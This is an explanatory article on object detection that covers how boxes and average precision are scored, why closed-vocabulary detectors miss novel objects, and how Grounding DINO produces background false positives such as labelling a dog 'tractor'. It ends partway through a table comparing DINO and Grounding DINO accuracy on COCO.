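# False positives in open-vocabulary object detectors and blind spots in closed-vocabulary ones

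## What an object detector reports and how its errors are counted

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a name for the object inside it. Factories use detectors for inspection, hospitals use them to read scans, and carmakers use them to spot pedestrians. A closed-vocabulary detector can output only the classes its makers fixed when they trained it. An open-vocabulary detector takes names or phrases as text (the prompt) and returns boxes for them, including names that had no boxes in its training data.

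Suppose someone wants to know whether a photograph of a golden retriever on grass contains a tractor. A closed-vocabulary detector with the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, will probably find the dog, because "dog" is one of its classes. "Tractor" is not, so the detector cannot report a tractor in any photograph, and its output doesn't help the user decide whether one is there. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector from 2023, accepts the prompt "tractor" and draws a box around the dog. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) shows it confidently labelling a golden retriever "tractor", so its box is weaker evidence of a tractor than it seems.

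### Boxes, scores and matches

Each item in a detector's output consists of a box, a label and a confidence score. The box is four numbers, such as the position of one corner plus a width and a height in pixels. The label is a class name or a phrase from the prompt. The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but boxes scored 0.6 may not be right 60% of the time.

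Detectors usually produce many more candidate boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores, so the user picks a threshold and drops every box that scores below it. There is no agreed threshold. Ruis and colleagues report some of their error counts at 0.25, while *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) mentions a video system that keeps only boxes above 0.8.

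To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same images, known as the ground truth. Two boxes around the same dog will almost never coincide to the pixel, so the comparison needs a measure of overlap. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area the two boxes share}}{\text{area the two boxes cover together}}$$

If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes an IoU of at least 0.5 as the standard requirement for a correct box.

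COCO's evaluation code (Hugging Face hosts a copy) matches the detector's boxes to ground-truth boxes one class at a time. Starting with the highest-scoring box, it matches each one to the unmatched ground-truth box it overlaps most, provided that the overlap reaches the required IoU. A detected box with a match is a true positive, and one without a match is a false positive. A ground-truth box still unmatched at the end is a false negative, an object the detector missed. Since each object can be matched only once, a second box on the same dog counts as a false positive even if it fits perfectly.

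In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) list several causes of false positives, including misplaced boxes, confusions between classes, duplicates, and boxes on real objects that the annotators never labelled. The box that labels the dog on the lawn a tractor is a different kind of error, called a background false positive. The photograph contains nothing that the prompt names, so no box could have been right, even one that fits the dog closely.

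The usual scoring of object detectors leaves out true negatives, one cell of the familiar two-by-two table. An image contains any number of rectangles with no tractor in them, and there is no natural way to count the ones a detector correctly ignored. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) goes further and says true negatives are omitted because failing to detect an absent object "holds no significance". That seems wrong for someone who has typed "tractor" to find out whether there is one. An empty list is the correct answer to the dog photograph, but a detector that returns it earns no credit.

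### Precision, recall and average precision

From the three counts come two ratios:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present that the detector found.

Say a photograph shows four dogs and a detector returns five boxes with the label "dog". In order of score:

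| Score | What the box frames | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first dog | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | second dog | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | first dog again | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | third dog | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | a tree stump | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detector misses the fourth dog at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only the top two boxes remain, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.5. At 0.5, precision and recall are both 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds the stump as a false positive without finding another dog.

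A detector therefore has one pair of precision and recall values for each threshold. Average precision (AP) combines these pairs into a single number so that researchers can rank detectors. The evaluator goes down the sorted list, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. By convention, the precision at any recall level is the highest that the detector reaches at that level or a higher one, which smooths out the dips. In the example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The AP is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

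COCO's code samples the precision-recall curve at 101 evenly spaced recall values for each of ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then averages the precision over recall values, thresholds and classes. Many papers call the average over classes mAP, for mean average precision, and *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes it as the most common metric in the field. Authors report it as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.525 and 52.5 are the same score.

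AP uses the scores only to rank the boxes, so, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, replacing them with any other scores that keep the same order leaves AP unchanged. Squeezing the five scores above into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 leaves AP at 0.69, but a threshold of 0.5 now keeps the duplicate and the stump. Dividing the original scores by ten also leaves AP at 0.69, but the same threshold now discards every dog. Two models with the same AP can therefore give very different detections to a user who sets a threshold.

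How much a false positive lowers AP depends on its place in the confidence ranking. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives the example of a detector that outputs ten boxes for ten objects, with one box wrong. If the wrong box is ranked last, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and AP is 0.9. If it is ranked first, precision never exceeds 0.9, and AP falls to 0.81. It is sensible to penalize a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, but the wrong box ranked last does not lower AP at all, since a detector that left it out would also score 0.9.

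*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) states that false positives ranked below the last correct box do not affect AP. The tree stump is one such false positive. If fifty more wrong boxes were added below it, AP would remain 0.69, but precision over the whole list would drop from 0.60 to about 0.05 (3 of 55).

AP can also give very different detectors the same score. Oksuz and colleagues construct three example detectors for a single image. The first finds half the objects and makes no mistakes, the second finds all of them but adds a near-duplicate for each, and the third falls in between. All three have an AP of 0.5. AP doesn't show which threshold to use either, and the same researchers found that the best threshold varied a good deal between classes and between detectors.

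AP still works for what it was designed to measure, and it allows a fair comparison between models whose scores run on different scales, without anyone having to agree on a threshold first. But it doesn't work for cases like the dog photograph. If the only class is "tractor" and no test image contains one, recall is zero divided by zero and AP is undefined. COCO's code leaves any class without objects out of the average, so a detector could draw a box labeled "tractor" in every image of such a test set without changing its score.

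### COCO and LVIS

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is one of two datasets that supply most of the figures in this field. It has 80 classes and about 118,000 training images. Its annotators labelled all 80 classes in every image, so a detector's box for a class with no ground truth in that image is an error, unless the annotators made a mistake.

Lin and colleagues chose COCO's 80 classes from 272 candidates, which they drew from an older dataset, a list of frequent words, and children aged four to eight whom they asked to name everything they could see. The researchers then voted, kept 91 and released 80. They included only "things", objects one can count, and excluded "stuff" such as sky and grass, so a COCO detector does not report a lawn. "Tractor" was not among the 272 candidates. The vehicles in the class list of OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.datasets.coco* are bicycle, car, motorcycle,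 airplane, bus, train, truck and boat.

LVIS (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation) labels COCO's images with a much longer list of classes, 1,203 in version 1.0. Most of the added classes are less frequent objects. *MosaicFusion* (2023) lists 405 frequent classes, 461 common ones and 337 rare ones, with each rare class appearing in ten training images or fewer.

Annotators could not check every image for that many classes, so *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) gives each class two sets of images. In the positive set, annotators have marked instances of the class, and in the negative set, they have confirmed that it does not appear. The evaluation scores a detector on each class only within that class's two sets. If the detector reports a canoe in an image that nobody checked for canoes, the box does not affect its score, so some false positives go uncounted. But a test for background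 false positives needs images in which a class is known to be absent, and the negative sets provide them.

Researchers also use LVIS to test detection of novel objects, meaning objects of a class that a given detector was not trained to box. A tractor, for example, is novel to a detector trained on COCO but may not be novel to another detector. Researchers commonly withhold the labels of the 337 rare classes during training and then measure AP on those classes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, prefer a stricter test, which they call zero-shot, in which the model has not used any of the test dataset's training images.

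### Two meanings of "open-set"

The Grounding DINO paper uses the term "open-set object detection" in its title and treats open-set, open-world and open-vocabulary detection as the same task in a footnote, but much of the literature distinguishes them. *A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation* (2023) traces open-set detection to the older problem of open-set recognition, in which a model must detect when an object belongs to none of its classes and give all such objects the single label "unknown".

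*Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes open-set from open-vocabulary models by the answers they may give. Base classes are the classes with labels in training. A model that is open-set in the older sense answers with a base class or "unknown", and need not identify the unknown object. An open-vocabulary model must correctly name objects from both base and novel classes.

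The two abilities are easy to confuse, but a detector can have one without the other. Miller and colleagues argue that a model which takes its classes from a prompt has only moved the closed list from the training data to the prompt. Their test prompts the detector with every class in the dataset except those present in the image, so every box it returns is an error. The dog photograph is a small version of this test. If a detector were open-set in the sense of rejecting names that do not fit, it would return nothing, or "unknown", when prompted with "tractor". Grounding DINO, described as open-set in its paper's title, returns a box labelled "tractor". From here on, "open-vocabulary" means only that a detector takes class names from text, not that it can reject what does not fit.

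### The trade-off

In *Pelican*, Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran (2024) describe a system that uses object detectors to check statements about images. In early experiments they ran into both of the failures above. They write that closed-vocabulary detectors "are more powerful but cannot detect novel objects", while open-vocabulary detectors may report objects that are not there. Many practitioners would recognise this, but it is based on one team's experience, and both claims need testing.

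"More powerful" could mean a higher AP on the classes the closed detector knows or fewer wrong boxes at the threshold someone actually uses, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. "May report" could mean on one image in a thousand or on most of them. AP scores don't measure how often this happens, so measuring it requires prompting detectors for things known to be absent and counting the boxes that score above a stated threshold.

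## Why a detector with a fixed list of classes cannot find novel objects

Closed-vocabulary detectors cannot detect novel objects, as Sahu and colleagues claim, because of how they are built and trained. If a detector's list of classes doesn't include tractors, its last layer has no output for them, and training pushes the network to treat objects outside the list as background.

### One output per class

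Faster R-CNN, a widely used closed-vocabulary detector, works in two stages. First, a region proposal network scores many rectangles across the image by how likely each is to contain an object, and passes on those with the highest scores. The second stage summarises each region as a feature vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to compute a corrected box and a score for every class.

The class scores come from a single layer with one set of weights per class. Combining the feature vector $f$ with the weights for class $l$ gives a raw score $g_l(f)$, called a logit. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, give the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities, shown here without its scaling constant:

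$$p(l \mid f) = \frac{\exp(g_l(f))}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} \exp(g_i(f))}$$

$C$ is the number of outputs. A detector trained on COCO has 80, or 81 if it includes one for "background", and none of them is for "tractor".

The formula divides by the sum over all outputs, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the region contains. Suppose a region around a tractor has a logit of 3.0 for "truck", 2.0 for "background" and 1.5 for "car", and the exponentials of the other 78 logits add up to 1. The probabilities are then 0.61 for "truck", 0.22 for "background" and 0.14 for "car", and a user with a threshold of 0.25 sees the label "truck". If the background logit were 5.0 instead, "background" would get 0.85 and "truck" 0.12, and the user would see no detection. No set of logits can produce the correct label, because "tractor" is not one of the classes.

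Other detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score, $1/(1+\exp(-g_l(f)))$. These scores need not add up to 1, so all 80 can be low at once and the detector can reject a region without a background output. It still can't report a tractor, and neither can a detector with a background output, because that output covers grass, sky and tractors alike.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, note that standard Faster R-CNN pipelines typically ignore a region's background score and report its most probable named class. When they instead discarded every region whose highest score was for background, precision on BDD-100K, a dataset of driving scenes, rose from 0.61 to 0.76 and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

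### Unlabelled objects count as background

A second cause is that training teaches the detector to treat objects outside its class list as background. COCO has a class for couches but none for pillows, so in a training photograph of a couch with a pillow on it, the annotators drew a box around the couch only. During training, a candidate region that overlaps an annotated box enough, typically with an IoU of at least 0.5, gets that box's class as its target. A region that doesn't overlap any box enough gets "background". If the pillow fills a tenth of the couch's box, a region that frames the pillow perfectly has an IoU of 0.1 with that box, so its target is "background".

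The training loss for that region is $-\log p(\text{background} \mid f)$. If the detector gives the pillow region 0.2 for "background" and 0.6 for "couch", the loss is 1.61. Each training step changes the weights to reduce this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for "background" and 0 for everything else. The step therefore pushes the background logit up with a strength of 0.8 and the couch logit down with a strength of 0.6. Once "background" reaches 0.9, the loss is only 0.11 and the updates are small. The region proposal network gets a similar correction, since its target for the pillow is "not an object".

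This happens again with other pillows in the training images. As *GOOD* (2022) explains, the model then treats similar objects in new images as background.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, observed the suppression during training. They followed one training image from Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, in which the annotators had labelled a sofa but missed two monitors and a chair. The detector repeatedly found the unlabelled objects before training on the image and missed them immediately afterwards. In a larger test, they deleted 10% of the labels at random. Detection of the unlabelled objects dipped each time the detector trained on their images, but it still improved over the first five passes through the dataset. Chairs and monitors are on the Pascal VOC list, so the detector kept learning to find them from labelled examples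 in other images. A detector trained on COCO gets no such examples of pillows, because COCO does not label them.

*Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough estimate of how much this suppression contributes to the blindness. The researchers trained detectors on 20 of COCO's classes and checked how well the boxes covered objects from the other 60, ignoring the labels. They measured average recall, which is recall averaged over several IoU thresholds, with 100 boxes allowed per image. A version of Faster R-CNN that only separated objects from background scored 25.5%. The score rose to 28.7% when the researchers kept regions overlapping the 60 unseen classes out of its background examples. Suppression therefore does some harm, but a detector without it still misses many novel objects.

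*Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) is a more recent attempt to fix this. It uses as background only regions that its method can identify as non-objects with high precision.

### No box, or the wrong name

When a photograph contains a novel object, a closed-vocabulary detector either draws no box on it or gives it a class from the list. For example, a detector with no tractor class might miss a tractor or label it a truck.

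Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, tested a detector with outputs for only 20 COCO classes on 15,704 objects from the other 60. For 32.7% of the objects, no candidate box reached an IoU of 0.5. The detector gave each of the remaining 67.3% one of its 20 labels, because it had no others. Trucks were not among the 20 classes, and the detector labelled them "car" in 66% of cases.

These figures cover candidate boxes before any confidence threshold is applied, so a user would see fewer wrong labels after thresholding. But a threshold doesn't remove them all. Joseph and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors often gave novel objects a known label with very high probability.

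Wu and colleagues counted such errors in detectors from the fast and popular YOLO family at a realistic threshold of 0.25. They collected two sets of 1,000 images meant to contain none of the classes a detector knew. One set showed objects similar to the known classes, and the other showed very different objects or scenes with nothing recognisable. Every box was therefore an error, although some boxes in the second set may have framed no object at all.

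The researchers then fine-tuned the detector, meaning that they continued its training on a modified dataset. They added about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and set the target for everything in those images to "background". They also tried a filter that compares the features of each detection with those of known objects and rejects it if they are too far apart. For the YOLO model trained on BDD-100K, the numbers of wrong boxes were:

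| Version | Similar objects | Different objects or none |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 |
| Original with filter | 363 | 371 |
| Fine-tuned | 133 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned with filter | 80 | 47 |

Wu and colleagues report a 91% reduction from the first row to the last. Fine-tuning alone produces an 84% reduction and lowers AP on the known classes by about one percentage point.

The method deliberately uses the same mechanism that suppresses the pillow. In one test, a detector trained on driving scenes drew over 1,000 "pedestrian" boxes on images of horses. Fine-tuning on 100 other horse images cut that to about 300. This is an improvement for a car that reacts to pedestrians, but the detector still cannot report a horse, so removing the wrong boxes leaves horses undetected.

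Wu and colleagues also found that the test images researchers had been using exaggerated this problem. One widely used set had 1,852 images that supposedly contained no known classes, but a detector trained on more than 500 classes found 220 known objects in 104 of them. Those objects made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors had found in the set, so a correct box on a car could count as an error. When a filter was set to keep 95% of known objects, counting these objects as unknown inflated the share of supposedly unknown objects that got through by 5.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

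The count of 220 is a detector's estimate. To build their cleaner test sets, the researchers ran an open-vocabulary detector, YOLOE, and removed any image in which it reported a known class. A false positive from YOLOE only removes a usable image, but a known object that YOLOE misses can stay in the test set.

### What counts as novel

A detector that lacks the word for an object may still have a class for it. Pascal VOC has a class "sofa", which COCO calls "couch". A COCO detector never outputs the word "sofa", but it can find sofas, and a table of synonyms is enough to translate the request. The network does not process the class names. People attach them to its numbered outputs, so replacing "couch" with "sofa" would leave every box and score unchanged.

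A Labrador is not a novel object for a COCO detector, because it belongs to the class "dog". The detector can find it and label it correctly, but can't distinguish it from a poodle, since both get the same label. If a synonym table translated "Labrador" to "dog", a search for Labradors would also return every poodle the detector found. Using a narrow class to search for a broader one is safer, because a box correctly labelled "dog" shows that the image contains an animal. However, a detector that has classes for only ten kinds of animal will miss or mislabel the others.

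A detector can also miss an object from a listed class because the setting is unusual, and to the user this looks the same as missing an object from an unlisted class. If the detector overlooks a bird standing on a kitchen counter, more varied training images could fix the problem, because the detector already has an output for birds. If tractors are not on its list, no number of extra bird images would make it report one.

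Wu and colleagues found that their filters often rated birds with rare shapes or colours as more unfamiliar than most of the truly novel objects, so a filter strict enough to reject the novel objects would also reject some real birds. Their YOLO model also made the opposite error, reporting birds in green, tree-filled scenes that had none. Maps of its internal activity highlighted the vegetation. A detector that relies on vegetation to find birds may well do worse where there is none, such as on a kitchen counter.

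### Detectors that find objects without naming them

The first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain objects without naming the objects, and researchers call such proposals class-agnostic. But this stage usually learns what an object is from the same labelled classes, with everything else treated as background, so it can still miss novel objects.

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2021 by removing the object-or-background classifier. Their Object Localization Network predicts how well a region fits an object, measured by its IoU and how well it is centred. It trains on regions that overlap labelled objects and uses no background examples. In the test with 60 unseen classes, average recall rose from 25.5% to 32.7%. Adding classifiers back to both stages reduced it to 26.5%.

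The network also beat Faster R-CNN on 109 images of cluttered robot bins in which the researchers had labelled every object, with an AP of 24.6 against 10.7. In one mistake, it boxed the head and the handle of a cleaning brush as two objects. It still learns what a well-fitting box looks like only from labelled classes, which *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) describes as a remaining source of bias.

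In the same year, Joseph and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, open-world object detection. An open-world detector labels novel objects "unknown". People then name the ones that interest them and supply examples, and the detector learns those classes without forgetting the old ones. Their system, ORE, used high-scoring proposals that overlapped no labelled object as training examples of "unknown". It still sometimes mistook a novel object for a known class, labelling one giraffe "unknown" and another "horse".

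The usual measure is unknown recall, the share of novel objects that get a box labelled "unknown". *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) points out that ordinary Faster R-CNN scores zero because it has no such label. *Open World DETR* (2022) lists 4.9% for a version of ORE without a component that relied on labelled unknown objects. On the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reached 43.5% in November 2026, compared with 24.6% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

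When Zhang and colleagues gave their detector a "not known" output, the share of novel objects that received only known labels fell from 67.3% to 0.4%. Yet the detector found only 0.52% of the novel objects, because it kept just 100 boxes per image and most of those were background. The new output covered both background and novel objects, and background scored higher on it, with a median of 0.84 against 0.69, because a novel object often looks a little like a known class and a patch of wall does not. They solved much of this problem by choosing the 100 boxes according to how well each was predicted to fit an object, an idea close to Kim's.

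*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) warns that high recall of novel objects can be misleading, since a detector can raise it just by labelling more boxes "unknown". In *DualMem*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the "unknown" boxes from three earlier open-world detectors. In every test that included novel objects, fewer than 10% of these boxes matched one. Between 46% and 67% matched no labelled object, and another 17% to 27% framed objects of known classes. The true results may be somewhat better, because COCO's annotators labelled only 80 classes and some of the unmatched boxes may contain real objects, such as pillows.

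These networks seem to contain the information needed to distinguish novel objects from background more accurately. Xiao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this using one detector's internal features. It scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the detector's own final score for "object" reached only 0.64. They also built a filter that cut background boxes from 7.35 to 3.04 per image with a small loss of recall, but setting it up required labelled examples of the kinds of objects the detector was supposed to find without labels.

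A box without a class name can still be useful. A robot can steer around an obstacle or pick up an object without knowing what it is, and annotators can look through "unknown" boxes for classes worth adding. But if fewer than one in ten of these boxes contains a novel object, the annotators will spend most of their time rejecting boxes, and the robot will often steer around empty space.

An unnamed box isn't enough to establish that a photograph contains a tractor, since it may frame a tractor, a hay bale or a piece of fence. Zhang and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assigning unknown objects to broad groups such as "vehicle" or "animal". In their test with 60 known classes, the method chose the right group for 49.5% of the novel objects that the detector had found, or 27% of all novel objects in the test. Even if the method correctly chose "vehicle", a person or a second model would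 still have to determine whether the object was a tractor.

### What it costs to add a class

The other way to find tractors is to add them to the list of classes. This barely changes the network. ORE describes each region with 2,048 numbers, so a new class needs 2,048 weights and usually one constant in the classification layer. Most of the effort goes into labelling and retraining.

Labelling is slow. Yang and colleagues cite about 30,000 worker hours for labelling the objects in COCO's 328,000 images, not including the time to mark their locations. Adding a single class would take far less time, but drawing boxes on a few hundred new tractor photographs isn't quite enough, because the old training images may contain tractors too. Any that stay unlabelled will count as background and counteract the new examples. Someone has to find them, or the training program has to leave out regions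 that might contain them. *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021) tested the second option with 30 labelled examples for each new class, and it raised AP on those classes by 4.4 points.

Retraining a detector on the new class alone takes little compute, but the detector loses most of its accuracy on the old classes. Joseph and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 20 classes, then continued with images labelled only for 20 others, and its mAP on the original classes fell from 56.2 to 4.1. The standard remedy is to store some old examples and train on them again. With at least 50 examples per class, mAP on the old classes recovered to 51.1. In the same test, ORE reached 46.8 with 10 per class.

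The loss is smaller when the list grows by one class. Joseph and colleagues trained ORE on 19 of the Pascal VOC classes and then added the last one, "tv". ORE then reached an mAP of 68.9 over all 20 classes, compared with 70.5 for a detector trained on all of them together. Training from scratch on the full dataset avoids that loss but requires a complete training run each time the list changes.

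## How Grounding DINO finds objects named in text

An open-vocabulary detector has a text encoder, a neural network that turns a word or phrase into a vector. The detector uses this vector in place of the weights that Faster R-CNN has to learn for each class. A user can therefore search for tractors by typing "tractor", without new labels or retraining.

### Comparing a region with a name

The detector also turns each region of the image into a vector of the same length. To score a name for a region, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the region around the golden retriever has the vector (2, 1, 0):

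| Name | Vector for the name | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| wolf | (1, −0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| tractor | (−1, 0.5, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Grounding DINO computes its scores with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which some closed-vocabulary detectors also use for yes-or-no decisions. With a threshold of 0.25, the prompt "tractor" correctly returns no boxes, but "wolf" returns a wrong one because its vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector for "dog".

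That closeness also makes novel objects detectable. Training adjusts the network until a region's dot product is high with its correct name and low with wrong ones. If the training images had boxes for dogs but none for wolves, the text encoder can still place "wolf" near "dog" because people use the two words in similar ways, so a region containing a wolf will probably score well for "wolf".

Some detectors divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine similarity. Here it is 0.94 for "dog" and −0.29 for "tractor". *Exploring Open-Vocabulary Models for Category-Free Detection* (Garcia-Fernandez, Cores and Mucientes) describes the matching this way and gives each region the name with the highest similarity, so every region gets a name from the prompt. If the prompt is just "tractor", the dog is named "tractor", and only the low similarity shows how bad the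 match is.

Grounding DINO can train on captioned images as well as ordinary detection datasets. The earlier detector GLIP treated detection as a form of phrase grounding, the task of linking phrases in a text to regions of an image (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *LLMDet*). A list of classes becomes a text such as "chair. fork. cup. cow.", and the detector can also learn from captions whose phrases people have linked to boxes. Grounding DINO uses the same method, and adding such captions to its training data raised the small version's zero-shot AP on COCO from 46.7 to 48.1.

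### From the prompt to the boxes

Grounding DINO adds text input to DINO, a closed-vocabulary detector. An image encoder called Swin Transformer turns the photograph into more than 10,000 vectors, each for one position at one of several scales. A text encoder called BERT splits the prompt into at most 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each. COCO's 80 names fit into one prompt, but the 1,203 names of LVIS do not, so testing on LVIS requires several prompts. Each image or text vector ends up with 256 numbers.

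The order and choice of names in a prompt such as "dog. tractor." are arbitrary, and Liu and colleagues did not want the vector for "dog" to depend on what came after it. They therefore block connections between different names inside the text encoder, but words within a name such as "golden retriever" can still affect each other.

Six feature-enhancer layers then mix the image and text vectors using attention. For each image vector, the network measures its similarity to every text vector, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to blend the text vectors into the image vector. It blends image vectors into each text vector in the same way. Each layer also mixes image vectors with other image vectors, and text vectors with other text vectors. After the sixth layer, the vector for a spot on the dog's back depends on both the prompt and the photograph.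 Ruis and colleagues trace the background false positives to this mixing of image and text.

The detector then picks 900 positions as candidates for boxes. If $X_I$ is the table of image vectors, one per row, and $X_T$ the table of text vectors, the selection is

$$I = \mathrm{Top}_{900}\left(\max_{\text{text tokens}} X_I X_T^{\top}\right)$$

The product $X_I X_T^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every image vector with every text vector. For each image position, the detector keeps only the highest dot product, which comes from the best-matching token. It then selects the 900 positions with the highest values.

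Here is the same selection with four positions, of which the detector keeps two. For simplicity, the example ignores the effect of the prompt on the image vectors and treats each name as one token:

| Position | Dot product with "dog" | Dot product with "tractor" |
|---|---|---|
| dog's head | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| dog's back | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| grass | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| sky | −2.2 | −2.0 |

For the prompt "dog. tractor.", the highest values are 3.5, 2.8, −0.4 and −2.0, so the detector keeps the dog's head and back. For "tractor" alone, it keeps the grass and the dog's back. Neither resembles a tractor, but the formula ranks the positions without requiring a minimum similarity. Grounding DINO therefore selects 900 candidates whether or not the photograph contains a tractor. Unlike SAM 3, a later model, it does not separately estimate whether the named object is present.

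The selected positions supply the starting boxes, which six decoder layers then refine. Each layer updates every candidate using the other candidates, more detail from the image vectors, and the text again. A final step computes the dot product of each candidate with each text token and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the prompt contains both "golden" and "retriever", a candidate on the dog gets a separate score for each word, and its label comes from the words that fit it.

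Grounding DINO can reject candidates at this point because the token scores need not add up to 1. All 900 candidates could score below the threshold for "tractor", and the user would see an empty list. This prevents false positives only if the scores are low when the object is absent.

### Early fusion and late interaction

Grounding DINO mixes text and image features before it predicts the boxes, a design Ruis and colleagues call early fusion. GLIP and LLMDet also use early fusion. In the alternative, late interaction, the network encodes image and text separately and compares them only at the end, as in the three-number example. OWL-ViT and its successor OWLv2 use late interaction.

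With late interaction, the vector for a region is the same for every prompt, so a program can encode a photograph once and then search it for any number of names, computing only a few dot products for each one. An early-fusion detector has to run its mixing layers again for every new prompt.

The names in a late-interaction prompt also don't affect each other's scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested this on about 15,000 forest images of people and lost belongings. They kept "person" in the prompt and changed the other names. OWLv2, a late-interaction model, had an AP of 58.0 for "person" with every prompt. GLIP's AP was 48.6 when the word stood alone and 58.7 when "gloves" followed it, and Grounding DINO's ranged from 55.2 to 58.7. Although Grounding DINO blocks the connections between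 names in its text encoder, the names can still affect each other through the image features.

Grounding DINO can detect the same classes less accurately when its prompt omits other class names. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, tested detectors on eight COCO classes per image, once with only those eight names in the prompt and once with all 80. They scored the same eight classes both times, using AP50 (AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5). The shorter prompt lowered the score of a large Grounding DINO model by 16.2 points, and a prompt with a single name lowered it by as much as 19.4. For OWLv2 and two other detectors whose image features do not depend on the text, the shorter prompt changed the score by less than half a point.

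For one photograph, the eight names included "bowl" but not "vase", and Grounding DINO labelled a vase "bowl" with a score of 0.29. The researchers found that adding the names of other objects in the picture recovered 12.4 of the 16.2 points of lost accuracy, even though the detector was not allowed to report them. Adding the same number of names for absent objects recovered only 0.65 points. Typing only "tractor" to find out whether a photograph contains one is therefore an unfavourable way to use an early-fusion detector. However, two of the eight detectors whose image processing depends on the text showed no loss.

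A longer prompt is not always better. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reported that Grounding DINO found 3,409 objects in aerial photographs when prompted with one class at a time, but only 218 when prompted with all classes together. Both results are very poor, since the photographs contained more than 86,000 objects. OWLv2 did best, with a recall of 24.7%.

In return, early fusion handles complicated phrases better. A late-interaction detector has to fit everything a prompt might ask about into the region's vector without access to the prompt. That is easy enough for "dog" but hard for "the dog to the left of the ball". An early-fusion detector can use the phrase while it is still processing the image.

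Grounding DINO still needs suitable training to find the one object that a phrase describes. On RefCOCO, which tests this task, the small version of the model was right 50% of the time after ordinary training. Its accuracy rose to 74% when Liu and colleagues added examples of the task to the training data, and to 89% after they fine-tuned the model on it.

For plain class names, the benefit of fusion is less clear. Liu and colleagues retrained the small model without mixing text and image in the feature enhancer. Its zero-shot AP fell from 46.7 to 45.8 on COCO and from 16.1 to 13.1 on LVIS, so fusion helped this detector, mainly on LVIS, which has more classes. But in the LVIS results of Ruis and colleagues, the early-fusion detectors had APs from 22.8 to 48.8, and two that they class as late interaction had 24.5 and 34.9. The ranges overlap, and the models differ in size and training data,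 so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design.

Ruis and colleagues count YOLO-World, a fast detector from 2024, as one of those two late-interaction models, but it shares traits with both groups. It encodes the names in advance, without reference to the image. However, *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) points out that the network uses these text vectors twice, first to combine image features and then to score the regions. Its image features therefore depend on the prompt. In the test with eight names, the shorter prompt lowered its score by about one point.

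### Whether closed-vocabulary detectors are more accurate

Sahu and colleagues called closed-vocabulary detectors "more powerful". If that means a higher AP on the classes a detector knows, Liu and colleagues' 2023 results on COCO allow a fairly direct test, because they include DINO, the closed-vocabulary detector on which Grounding DINO is based:

| Model | Vocabulary | AP before training on COCO | AP after training on COCO |
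|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, large | closed | not reported | 62.5 |
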